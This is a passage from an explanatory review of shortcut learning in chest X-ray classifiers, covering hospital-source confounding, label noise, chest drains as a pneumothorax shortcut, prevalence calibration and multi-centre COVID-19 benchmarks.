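Anyone can calculate such a score from the counts. Let *p* be the share of the pneumonia images that come from the high-rate hospital, and *q* the share of the controls that do. The rule ranks a pair correctly when the pneumonia image is from the high-rate hospital and the control is from the other one, which happens in *p*(1 − *q*) of pairs. When both images come from the same hospital they tie, and a tie counts as half. Adding the two parts and simplifying gives

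AUROC(hospital only) = (1 + *p* − *q*) / 2

Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images (*p* = 0.915) and 27,881 of the 138,648 controls (*q* = 0.201). The formula gives 0.857 for the full data, close to the 0.861 on the test images.

The score measures the degree of source confounding. If every patient comes from one source and every control from another, as in the COVID-19 benchmarks, *p* is 1, *q* is 0 and the score is 1. If the hospitals have equal disease rates, *p* equals *q* and the score is 0.5, even if the hospitals are easy to tell apart.

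The counts also show that the pooled network's AUROC of 0.931 came mostly from comparisons between hospitals. Of all the pairs of a pneumonia image and a control, about 73% match a Mount Sinai pneumonia image with an NIH control, 2% are the reverse, and 25% have both images from the same hospital. Since the network's AUROCs within the hospitals were 0.805 and 0.733, it must have ranked about 98% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. Always ranking the Mount Sinai image higher would have been right in 97.7% of them. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and using the network's scores only to order images within each hospital, would have given an AUROC of 0.929.

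Some of that cross-hospital success may not have come from a shortcut. The networks trained at a single hospital could not have learned that the two rates differ, but by the same calculation they ranked 79% (NIH) and 89% (Mount Sinai) of the cross-hospital pairs correctly. Mount Sinai's patients were 63 years old on average, compared with 47 at NIH, and most had their X-rays at the bedside because they were too unstable to travel. Their pneumonia may have been easier to see. The rate rose to 98% only when the network trained on both hospitals.

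### Recognising the hospital and the department

A classifier can use the hospital system as a shortcut only if it can recognize the system from the image. Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify the hospital system, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images, both over 99.9%, and for 95.6% of Indiana images. The metal tokens that mark a patient's left or right side were a strong clue, but the network could identify the source of an NIH image from most regions without them.

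Training and testing at one hospital doesn't rule out source confounding. At Mount Sinai, a network correctly separated all 6,254 bedside X-rays in the test set into those from the inpatient wards and those from the emergency department. Zech and colleagues later found that the two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark inverted. The departments also had different pneumonia rates, 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

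In this case, however, the confounding is slight. The wards supplied 28,841 of the images and the emergency department 2,235. The formula gives a score of 0.51 to a rule based only on the department, so even a network that recognised the department perfectly would gain almost nothing from it.

### Changing only the disease rates

Hospitals differ in many ways besides their pneumonia rates, so the natural data cannot show that the difference in rates caused the inflated score. Zech and colleagues therefore built five artificial cohorts. Each had 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and equal rates in men and women. The cohorts differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each cohort and tested it on held-out images from the two hospitals and on the Indiana images. The hospital-only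 column below comes from the formula.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate, NIH | Hospital-only score | Internal AUROC | External AUROC (Indiana) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospitals had equal disease rates, the internal and external scores were nearly the same. Every unequal split raised the internal score, by 0.07 to 0.16, but none of that gain carried over to Indiana.

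This is the strongest causal evidence in the study because the researchers set each hospital's pneumonia rate while holding the hospitals, the number of patients and the overall rate constant. The internal score rose whichever hospital had the higher rate. Moving the cases to the NIH raised it from 0.739 to 0.849, whereas it should have fallen if pneumonia were just easier to see at Mount Sinai.

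The scores in the external column are much less certain because the Indiana set had only 39 pneumonia images. The 95% ranges overlap, at 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced cohort and 0.552 to 0.730 for the first row. The experiment firmly shows that the internal gain was false, but it only suggests that the confounded networks were also worse at detecting pneumonia in new patients.

### Matching the rates before training

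One remedy, suggested by the balanced cohort, is to discard controls from the low-rate hospital until both hospitals have the same rate. This prevalence matching brings the hospital-only score down to 0.5, but it can discard a lot of data. Matching Mount Sinai's rate would leave the NIH data with only about 2,600 of its 110,767 controls.

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, tested matching on a larger scale, using nine labels and images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray8 and PadChest. They trained one DenseNet-121 on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second, then evaluated both models on test images from the two collections. They measured accuracy in the worst of four groups, the diseased and non-diseased images from each hospital. AUROC on the pooled images can rise while accuracy in one of these groups falls.

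Adding images from a second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included that hospital. In 37 of those 47, accuracy rose in the groups where a guess based on the hospital would be right and fell in the others, as would happen if the classifier were using the hospital to predict disease.

Matching the hospitals' disease rates improved the result in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital had hurt, but only 33 of those 45 then beat a network trained on one hospital. Matching made the result worse in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the second hospital had helped, probably because it discarded so many images. When Compton and colleagues kept the size of the training set fixed, adding a second hospital hurt performance in 51% of comparisons without matching and in 16% with it.

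Adding training images from a second hospital helped pneumonia detection little and often hurt it, but almost always improved detection of an enlarged heart. Compton and colleagues suggest that a network relies less on clues to the hospital when the disease is easy to see. Pneumonia rates in their four collections range from 1.3% to 6.8%. By the formula, predicting pneumonia from the hospital alone would score between 0.53 and 0.65 for any pair of collections, so confounding far milder than in the 2018 study may be enough to hurt performance.

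Another approach keeps all the images and trains the network to produce features that reveal less about their source. *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction* (Bouaziz and Chebouba, 2026) trained a ResNet-18 on unlabelled NIH and CheXpert images, with and without a penalty for features that reveal the collection. With the penalty, a simple classifier could still identify an image's collection from these features with 85.0% accuracy, compared with 98.9% without it and 50% by guessing. The paper then fitted a pneumonia classifier to each network's features using NIH labels. The average AUROC on the RSNA pneumonia set was 0.780 without the penalty and 0.724 with it, and the results with the penalty varied widely between runs.

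This result has two limitations. The pneumonia labels came from one hospital, so the penalty had no link between source and disease to remove. Bouaziz and Chebouba also treat RSNA as a new hospital, but its images come from ChestX-ray14, so the test had new labels but not a new source.

### Four large collections and seven networks

Neural networks can still identify the hospital an X-ray came from. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained a DenseNet-161 to name the source of images from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and PadChest. They used only back-to-front views, so the network could not rely on the patient's position. It correctly identified the source of 89.7% of the CheXpert images and at least 99.9% of the images from the other three collections.

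They also trained seven network designs on each collection and tested them on all four. The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the seven, averaged over six labels that include pneumonia, pneumothorax and "No Finding". The internal tests are on the diagonal.

| Trained on | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on MIMIC-CXR | Tested on ChestX-ray14 | Tested on PadChest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.74–0.85 | 0.56–0.70 | 0.48–0.61 | 0.54–0.88 |
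| MIMIC-CXR | 0.50–0.58 | 0.76–0.89 | 0.48–0.74 | 0.49–0.86 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.51–0.69 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.72–0.90 |
| PadChest | 0.53–0.65 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.81–0.83 | 0.92–0.94 |

Rafferty and Rajan conclude that the pairing of training and test collections matters more than the network design. Many of the external scores are close to chance, including those of networks trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert, although the same software labelled both collections.

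Learning to recognise the source cannot explain why these networks failed, because each trained on a single collection, where every image had the same source. The losses must come from shortcuts within each collection, such as cues to the device or department, or from differences between collections in the images, labels and patients.

Some of the losses may also come from the training. Each design was trained only once on each collection, and two similar networks trained on CheXpert scored 0.880 and 0.543 on PadChest. Other researchers report much smaller losses. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, the score of a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 fell only from 0.857 to 0.824 on CheXpert images that radiologists had labelled by consensus. The score of Rafferty and Rajan's DenseNet-161 fell from 0.921 to 0.516 between the same two collections.

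### How much of a loss comes from the labels

A classifier can score lower at a new hospital without making any new mistakes if the labels there are worse or follow a different convention. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 120 images from each of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, 20 for each label. The radiologists agreed with 45% and 40% of the pneumonia labels in MIMIC-CXR, and with 35% and 15% in CheXpert. At least one radiologist disputed the label of 70 CheXpert images, and the original written report supported the radiologist for 64 of these, so the disagreement was not only a difference of opinion about hard images.

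The effect on a score is easy to estimate. Suppose that a share *e* of the images labelled pneumonia have no pneumonia, and that the classifier ranks them like ordinary controls. If its true AUROC is *A*, its measured AUROC is

(1 − *e*) × *A* + *e* × 0.5

With 60% of the pneumonia labels wrong, a perfect detector would score 0.70. Label errors of this size can explain a large part of many drops in score on external data. They cannot explain a fall to 0.52, because the radiologists accepted about half of the CheXpert labels overall, and a perfect detector would still score about 0.75 against those labels.

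Scores can also rise when the labels improve. The DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14 scored 0.829 on images from its training hospital and 0.893 on VinDr-CXR, where five radiologists had agreed on each label. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* attributes the higher score to cleaner labels.

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) argue in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* that labels cause more of the trouble than images do. They reasoned that a change in the images should hurt performance on most findings. In their tests, networks detected an enlarged heart and fluid around the lung well across collections, but not pneumonia. Networks trained elsewhere did badly on the NIH pneumonia labels but well on those of other collections, which suggests that the problem lies in the NIH labels. When other groups relabelled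 NIH images, the F1 score for agreement on pneumonia was as low as 10%. Cohen and colleagues recommend naming a task after its data, as in "NIH Pneumonia", because the definition of the disease differs between collections.

Even careful annotators disagree about which X-rays show pneumonia. *Rethinking Clinical Relevance in Chest X-ray Machine Learning* (2026) reports several people's labels for the same set of about 650 X-rays. Two annotators who looked at the images found 0 and 10 cases of pneumonia, and two who read the reports found 1 and 11. A classifier's pneumonia score on such a set would depend heavily on whose labels the researchers chose.

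Labelling also contributed to the gap in pneumonia rates between Zech and colleagues' hospitals. Their software marked a Mount Sinai image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other two hospitals. Some of Mount Sinai's 34.2% rate therefore comes from the looser standard, and a network trained on the pooled images could exploit that as easily as a real difference in disease.

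### Different patients

Sicker controls can also lower a score, because they are harder to tell from pneumonia patients, as they were from tuberculosis patients. Fluid around the lung appears on 46% of the Mount Sinai images and 12% of the NIH images, so Mount Sinai's controls were much sicker. This alone could explain why the NIH network's score fell from 0.750 to 0.695 there.

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, measured how much classifier scores change with the dataset used for testing. They took 18 public foundation models, networks that developers train once on large image collections and others then reuse. They described each X-ray by its similarity to 1,024 reference X-rays and fitted classifiers for chest findings on MIMIC-CXR. The average AUROC fell by 0.077 on CheXpert and 0.040 on ChestX-ray14,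 and did not change significantly on PadChest or VinDr-CXR. The largest fall, 0.151, was on VinDr-PCXR, a collection of children's X-rays.

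## Pneumothorax images that show the treatment

A network trained on pooled pneumonia images can raise its score by recognising the hospital. With pneumothorax, the misleading clue can be the treatment, so it can appear even when every image comes from one hospital. The standard treatment is a chest drain, a flexible tube in the chest that lets out the air around the lung. The tube shows up on every X-ray taken while it is in place, such as those that check whether the lung is expanding again.

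A drain in the image means a doctor has already made a diagnosis. A classifier that has learned to recognise drains can flag many pneumothorax patients correctly without detecting air around the lung. It will miss untreated patients. It will also raise false alarms for patients whose drain is there to remove fluid, or whose lung has already re-expanded.

### One dedicated collection and two general ones

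SIIM-ACR, which two American radiology societies released for a 2019 competition, covers only pneumothorax. It has 12,047 images, of which 2,669 show a pneumothorax, each with an outline of the affected area, according to *Clinical Domain Knowledge-Derived Template Improves Post Hoc AI Explanations in Pneumothorax Classification* (2024). The images come from ChestX-ray14, so the controls include patients with other diseases. Testing on these patients can reveal whether a classifier only detects illness, but it can't reveal whether a classifier detects chest drains unless enough of them have drains too.

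ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert cover many diseases but have the same flaw, and neither came with labels for chest drains. Researchers had to look for drains in the images before they could find out how much drains matter. The pneumothorax labels, which software extracted from reports, are also unreliable. *Detection of the location of pneumothorax in chest X-rays* describes the 5,302 ChestX-ray14 images labelled as pneumothorax as a mixture of images with and without the condition.

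### Scores with and without a drain

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet-121 that another researcher had trained on ChestX-ray14. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a dataset contains unrecognised groups of cases, on which a classifier may perform differently. A radiologist reviewed the model's mistakes and found that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed were in patients without a drain. The radiologist then labelled the pneumothorax images in the test set as showing a drain or not.

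The AUROC was 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, against 0.87 overall. Positive predictions were correct 90% of the time for the group with drains and 60% for the group without. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced these results with drain labels from a different source, a detector trained on MIMIC-CXR images whose reports mentioned drains.

The overall score depends on how many of the patients have been treated. An AUROC is a share of pairs, so it is a weighted average over groups of diseased images just as it is over groups of controls. If a share *d* of the pneumothorax images show a drain, and the controls stay the same,

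AUROC(overall) = *d* × AUROC(drain) + (1 − *d*) × AUROC(no drain)

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that 80% of the test pneumothoraces had a drain. That share would give an overall score of 0.91, but they report 0.87, which fits a share of about 59%. The radiologist labeled 1,592 images, fewer than the 2,665 that carry the pneumothorax label in the official test set, so the 80% may describe only some of those 2,665. The mismatch does not affect the gap between the scores with a drain (0.94) and without one (0.77).

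The lower score matters more in practice. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal, while a treated one is usually harmless. Hospitals would mainly use a detector to find undiagnosed patients, so an alert about a patient who already has a drain is of little use. *Automated detection of moderate and large pneumothorax on frontal chest X-rays*, for instance, describes models meant to prioritize urgent images that a radiologist might otherwise not read until morning.

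### Looking for groups that nobody labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. A specialist can list the important ones in advance and label the test images accordingly, which works only for groups the specialist thinks of. A specialist can instead examine the classifier's errors, which is how the drains were discovered. Finally, an algorithm can cluster the images by the network's internal representation of them, and a person can then inspect the clusters with the most errors.

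Clustering the same pneumothorax images produced one cluster with more errors, where 17% of images showed drains, and one with fewer errors, where 84% did. The method did not separate the known groups in a collection of arm and hand X-rays, so it can miss a problem. Checking a classifier's scores by age, sex or X-ray machine is not enough either. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) warns that clinically important failures do not always match the information developers have on file, and a chest drain is a good example.

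Networks detect tubes easily. In *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial product on breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous lines. Several of them worked for the company that made it. The product detected all three with an AUROC above 0.99, but scored 0.86 to 0.91 at judging whether a tube was in the right place. Among central lines, it was weakest on the thin ones inserted through the arm.

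### The same gap in CheXpert

Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues repeated the drain comparison with different training data and annotators. Two data science students with no experience of medical images studied guides to chest drains and then labelled CheXpert images independently. They discussed their disagreements, discarded any images they could not settle, and continued until they had 300 pneumothorax images with a drain.

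The team trained networks on up to 24,000 CheXpert images, half of them with pneumothorax. Each test set had 300 pneumothorax images and 300 controls, and none of the controls had a drain. The team varied only the share of pneumothorax images with a drain. The table gives the AUROCs for the largest training set.

| Pneumothorax images in the test set | Tested on CheXpert | Tested on ChestX-ray14 |
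|---|---|---|
| All with a drain | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with a drain | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with a drain | 0.767 | 0.655 |

Replacing the mixed set with one that has no drains lowers the score by 0.04 on CheXpert and 0.09 on ChestX-ray14. The networks were not trained on ChestX-ray14, so the advantage on images with drains carries over to a second collection. An external test would not expose this shortcut if its patients had drains too.

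More training data raised all the scores but only slightly narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows. When the training set grew from 4,000 to 24,000 images, the gap fell from 0.10 to 0.08 on CheXpert and from 0.17 to 0.16 on ChestX-ray14.

### Drains and the difference between men and women

Several studies had found that chest X-ray classifiers perform differently for men and women, even when trained on equal numbers of each. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) cropped the breasts out of the images to test whether the shadow they cast over the lungs was the cause, and the gaps remained. Which sex did better also varied between datasets, which suggests that the gaps come more from the data than from anatomy.

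Olesen, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Slicing Through Bias*, traced much of the gap between men and women in pneumothorax classification to drains. They trained a ResNet-50 on CheXpert and on ChestX-ray14, kept images with drain labels out of training, and repeated this with ten random splits. In the labelled CheXpert images, 50.5% of men and 50.2% of women with pneumothorax had a drain. Among controls, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had one.

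The formula for a rule based only on the hospital, (1 + *p* − *q*) / 2, also works for a rule based only on whether a drain is visible, where *p* is the share of pneumothorax images that show a drain and *q* is the share of control images that do. It gives 0.64 for men and 0.68 for women. A classifier that relied entirely on drains would therefore look better at diagnosing women, only because a smaller share of the women without pneumothorax had a drain.

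Olesen and colleagues' network had significantly different AUROCs for men and women on a CheXpert test set where drains appeared at their natural frequency. When they made drains equally common in both sexes, the difference was no longer significant. This is good evidence that drains cause a large part of the difference, though a non-significant result does not rule out a smaller gap. Accompanying diseases also differed between the images the network classified best and worst. This could be another cause of the gap, but they did not test it separately.

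Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues also found higher scores for women but did not determine the cause. The imbalance among controls cannot directly explain their result, because none of their test controls had a drain. In ChestX-ray14, the imbalance is among the pneumothorax patients, with drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women. That should favour men, which may be one reason the gap differs between datasets.

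### Inside a vision-language model

The early studies all used networks trained on labelled images. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, ran the drain comparison on six vision-language models without further training. They scored the models by precision and sensitivity, adjusted for prevalence. Five of the six scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax patients had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, could hardly detect pneumothorax, with an AUROC of 0.45 on MIMIC-CXR.

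In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (August 2026), Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues investigated where in one of these models the drain makes a difference. MedCLIP processes images with a ResNet-50, which has 16 blocks of layers in sequence. Early blocks respond mainly to fine texture and edges, and later ones to larger objects. Without changing the network, the team attached a probe, a very simple classifier, to the output of each block and another at the end of the network. They trained all 17 probes on ChestX-ray14 to detect pneumothorax.

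They then measured each probe's confidence, meaning how far its output lay from 0.5, for four groups of test images: pneumothorax with and without a drain, and controls with and without one. Confidence stayed low in all four groups until block 13, where it rose to between 0.35 and 0.41 for the pneumothorax images but stayed below 0.25 for the controls. It was higher for controls with a drain than for controls without one. A drain is a small object, and earlier work with artificial images had found that small objects such as a red square affect the later layers, while uniform noise affects the earlier ones.

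The evidence is suggestive at best. Most of the separation at block 13 is between pneumothorax images and controls, as expected from any probe that detects the disease. Only the difference among the controls suggests an effect of the drain, and the confidence measure does not distinguish confident false alarms from confident correct answers. A probe trained to detect drains would show more directly where the network represents them.

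MedCLIP's final AUROC was 0.840 for the images with drains and 0.812 for those without. This gap of 0.03 is probably not comparable with the 0.17 gap that Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reported. If both groups had shared the same controls, the overall AUROC would be the weighted average of the two scores, 0.830, but Pedersen and colleagues report 0.839. They seem to have compared patients who have drains with controls who have drains, and patients without drains with controls without them. A drain cannot help a classifier within either group, so the small gap is weak evidence about whether the model relies on drains.

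### Correcting the scores for the drain

Kina and Petersen's *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (September 2026) proposed a remedy that treats the shortcut as a calibration problem. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the images it scores at 0.8 have the disease. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of pneumothorax images and controls, and 75% of the pneumothorax images show a drain but only 25% of the controls do. The prevalence is then 75% among images with a drain and 25% among the rest. A classifier calibrated on these data has to give higher scores to images with a drain. In a ward where the drain does not predict the disease, the scores are too high for images with a drain and too low for the rest.

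The correction adjusts each group's scores to the same prevalence. A score *r* corresponds to odds of *r* / (1 − *r*). Dividing these odds by the group's odds of disease, which are 3 for images with a drain and 1/3 for the others, adjusts them to a prevalence of 50%. For example, a control with a drain that scores 0.6 has odds of 1.5, which fall to 0.5, a new score of 0.33. An untreated pneumothorax that scores 0.4 has odds of 0.67, which rise to 2, a new score of 0.67. The two images are now in the right order. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a separate correction curve for each group on validation images, weighted so that both groups had the same prevalence.

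They deliberately built training and validation sets from CheXpert and SIIM-ACR with the 75% skew. The test set had 100 images, 25 each of pneumothorax with a drain, pneumothorax without one, controls with a drain and controls without one. They split these images into two tests. In the aligned test, only the pneumothorax patients have drains, so the shortcut gives the right answer. In the misaligned test, only the controls have drains, so it gives the wrong one. The table shows AUROCs averaged over ten runs.

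| Network and data | Aligned, before | Misaligned, before | Aligned, after | Misaligned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.226 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.496 | 0.893 | 0.731 |
| MedSigLIP, CheXpert | 0.893 | 0.568 | 0.757 | 0.874 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.898 | 0.642 | 0.730 | 0.893 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet trained on CheXpert ranked a control with a drain above an untreated pneumothorax in 77% of pairs. Kina and Petersen also tested two large medical models, MedSigLIP and MedImageInsight, which they kept unchanged, training only a small classifier on their outputs. Both relied on the drain less than the DenseNet did, but still clearly. Kina and Petersen conclude that the DenseNet had kept useful information about the disease and that the fault lay mostly in its last step, which turns that information into a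 score.

The correction goes too far for the two large models. Their misaligned scores end up higher than their aligned ones, so images without a drain have an advantage after correction.

The correction moves the two groups relative to each other, but it uses a curve that only rises, so it cannot reorder the images within a group. If a hospital uses the classifier only on patients without drains, the correction can help it choose a threshold but will not make the classifier better at telling untreated patients from controls. The hospital must also know whether each new patient has a drain. Each score in the table is based on only about 50 test images, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

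### Training a network to ignore drains

Changing how a classifier is trained can improve how it ranks untreated patients. In Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues (2026), *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model*, a clinician asked a coding agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.6 for a pneumothorax classifier that did not depend on chest drains. ChestX-ray14 has no drain labels, so the agent proposed training a drain detector first. The agent then used the detector's output to balance the training images, and penalised the classifier for internal features that revealed whether a drain was present.

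The partial correlation between the classifier's pneumothorax predictions and the presence of a drain fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that came from images with a drain fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% expected if drains had no influence. The AUROC on images without drains rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR, from 0.873 to 0.963 on VinDr-CXR, and from 0.701 to 0.898 on images from a hospital in Nagoya. SIIM-ACR comes from the same source as the training images, so the other two results are better evidence that the gain transfers to other sources.

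The agent's instructions for users recommend the classifier for patients who may have a pneumothorax but have no drain yet. According to the instructions, nobody has validated it for patients who already have a drain, among whom its sensitivity was 55%. A benchmark with many treated patients would lower this classifier's score even though it is good at detecting untreated pneumothoraces, which is the task that matters.

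### Wires, leads and other devices

Devices other than drains can also act as shortcuts. Olesen and colleagues also studied atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue, and noticed cables from heart monitors in many images. They labelled 100 images from the cluster where their network did best and 100 from the cluster where it did worst. Among images with atelectasis, cables appeared in 99% of the best cluster and 50% of the worst. Among controls, they appeared in 10% of the best and 95% of the worst. The network evidently used the cables as a sign of disease, although Olesen and colleagues are not radiologists and did not test this by editing images.

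Large multimodal models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can show the same tendency. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) prompted OpenFlamingo-4B to label each of 400 CheXpert images as normal or abnormal. Half of the images were normal.

To find out what influenced OpenFlamingo's answer, the researchers used another model to score how well each of about 10,000 English words fitted each image. For each word, they found the direction in OpenFlamingo's internal activations that best tracked this score, and calculated how much a small step in that direction would raise the probability of the answer "abnormal". They repeated the analysis with 25 random splits of the images. One of the top words was "wiring". The images that matched it most strongly showed pacemakers, heart-monitor leads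 and other support devices, but the paper does not mention chest drains among them.

The method estimates what the model uses, not just what correlates with its answers. In tests on artificial images with a misleading feature, it identified the direction of that feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method based on correlation alone. The word attached to a direction can still be wrong. On photographs of skin, for example, "tattoo" turned out to mean the ink that dermatologists use to mark a spot for biopsy. The team confirmed this by adding purple dots to skin images, but did not add or remove wires on X-rays, so "wiring" remains a well-supported hypothesis.

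### Is the drain really a fault?

A drain is legitimate evidence when the task is to describe an image. *MEDLAYXPLAIN* (2026), a benchmark for explaining medical images to patients, includes model answers that mention both a pneumothorax and the tube that treats it, as a radiologist's report would. A pacemaker is likewise evidence about the patient's heart. This reasoning fails when a hospital uses the score to find new cases, because those patients don't have a drain yet. Even in a description, a model should report the drain as a drain and check separately for air, since the lung may have re-expanded.

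Drain labels are also imperfect. *Augmenting Chest X-ray Datasets with Non-Expert Annotations* (Cheplygina, Damgaard and colleagues, 2023) describes NEATX, a public set of drain labels for ChestX-ray14 images. Two researchers without medical training labelled the images and kept only the 3,543 on which both were certain. A detector trained on their labels scored 0.90 to 0.93 when tested against a radiologist's labels. The NEATX labels are therefore good enough for training, but Cheplygina and colleagues warn against using them to claim that one algorithm beats another.

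The drain labels for the controls are automatic and weaker, because NEATX covers only pneumothorax images. The detector that supplied Pedersen and colleagues' labels marked a drain in 10,494 of 22,931 controls, or 46%, about two to three times the rate among the hand-labelled CheXpert controls. They inspected five images and found that three marked "no drain" did show one. Kina and Petersen's detector had an AUROC of 0.84 on just 60 images, though they kept only its most confident predictions. Random labelling errors would make the two groups more alike and hide part of the gap, so they are unlikely to have created it, especially since the largest gap came from a radiologist's labels.

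Treated pneumothoraces may also be easier to see, because doctors are more likely to drain large ones, and large ones are more obvious on an X-ray. Some of the gap between 0.94 and 0.77 could therefore be a spectrum effect. But a working drain removes the air, so a pneumothorax may look smaller than it did before treatment.

Pneumothorax size cannot explain all the evidence, because Olesen and colleagues found that their networks gave higher pneumothorax scores to images with drains even among controls, who have no pneumothorax. Networks can also detect untreated cases. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUROCs above 0.94 after excluding every image with a drain, although its patients and controls differ from those in ChestX-ray14.

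No study described here compares treated and untreated pneumothoraces of the same size. SIIM-ACR would allow this comparison, since its outlines give the size of each pneumothorax and other researchers have labelled drains in many of its images.

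## Choosing the controls and the decision threshold

Researchers exposed most of the faults described so far by testing the same classifier on different images. This approach can also guide the design of a test set. The designer decides which patients count as diseased, who the controls are and where the threshold lies, and each decision affects the result.

### A UK benchmark with altered controls

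In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published COVID-19 designs, including COVID-Net, on hospital images instead of merged public collections. Many of the original papers had reported AUROCs above 0.90. The National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database supplied the training images, 20,515 X-rays from 25 UK hospital centres, of which 8,337 were positive. An X-ray counted as positive if the patient had a positive laboratory test between 14 days before the X-ray and 28 days after.

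They tested the networks on 824 held-out images from the same database, 11,204 from the Leeds hospitals, which they had kept out of training, and 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain.

The records of some Leeds patients also stated whether they had a pneumonia other than COVID-19. Harkness and colleagues used these patients to make two altered test sets. The first excluded everyone with another pneumonia, so the controls had no pneumonia. The second counted those patients as positive, so the task became detecting pneumonia of any kind. The table gives the AUROCs for all ten networks and for Xception, the best of them.

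| Test set | Positives | Controls | Ten networks | Xception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK database | COVID-19 | Everyone else | 0.63–0.75 | 0.75 |
| Leeds, all patients | COVID-19 | Everyone else | 0.65–0.78 | 0.78 |
| Leeds, other pneumonias removed | COVID-19 | No pneumonia | 0.73–0.88 | 0.88 |
| Leeds, other pneumonias counted as positive | Any pneumonia | No pneumonia | 0.66–0.75 | 0.75 |
| Granada | COVID-19 | Everyone else | 0.59–0.71 | 0.71 |

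All ten networks scored higher when the other pneumonias were excluded. Xception would have scored 0.88 on a benchmark built that way, but it scored 0.78 on the full range of Leeds patients.

Xception's precision, the share of flagged images that are COVID-19, also rose from 0.34 to 0.98, but this is weak evidence of the network's performance. Its accuracy, sensitivity and precision together imply that nearly 90% of the images in the first altered set are positive, so almost any image it flagged would be positive. The paper lists 3,948 images for this set and 1,451 for the second, but these numbers are almost certainly swapped, because removing patients cannot make a set larger. Swapping them back gives both sets roughly 160 to 170 controls, as expected, since the controls are the same people.

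Together, the two altered sets show how well the networks distinguished COVID-19 from other pneumonias. The positives in the second set are a mixture of the two, so its AUROC is a weighted average of the scores for each group. About a third of the positives have COVID-19, so Xception's 0.75 is the weighted average of 0.88 for COVID-19 and about 0.68 for the other pneumonias. The same calculation gives scores between 0.59 and 0.71 on the other pneumonias for all ten networks. These scores are higher than the 0.5 or so expected from a network that responded only to COVID-19, but lower than those expected from one that responded to any pneumonia, which would score as high on the other pneumonias as on COVID-19.

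Harkness and colleagues' direct count is consistent with this. At a threshold of 0.5, Xception mislabelled 40% of the other pneumonias as COVID-19, and a version trained on images cropped to the lungs mislabelled 51%.

They judged each network by how its score changed between the full Leeds set and the any-pneumonia set, and concluded that the four weakest had not learned to separate COVID-19 from other pneumonias. But the patients also differ between those sets. The two altered sets have the same controls, and every network's score falls by 0.06 to 0.13 between them, so even the weakest had learned something specific to COVID-19 or to the patients who had it.

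Results on the Granada images show that the choice of diseased patients matters too. Radiologists had graded each positive image by severity, and Xception missed 33% of the severe cases, 70% of the moderate ones, 94% of the mild ones and 99% of those in which the radiologists saw no sign of the disease. Its sensitivity at the 0.5 threshold was 0.65 in Leeds and 0.30 in Granada. These scores measure slightly different things, because Granada used a much shorter window than Leeds and counted an X-ray as positive only within 24 hours of a positive test.

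### Patients who were already likely to have the disease

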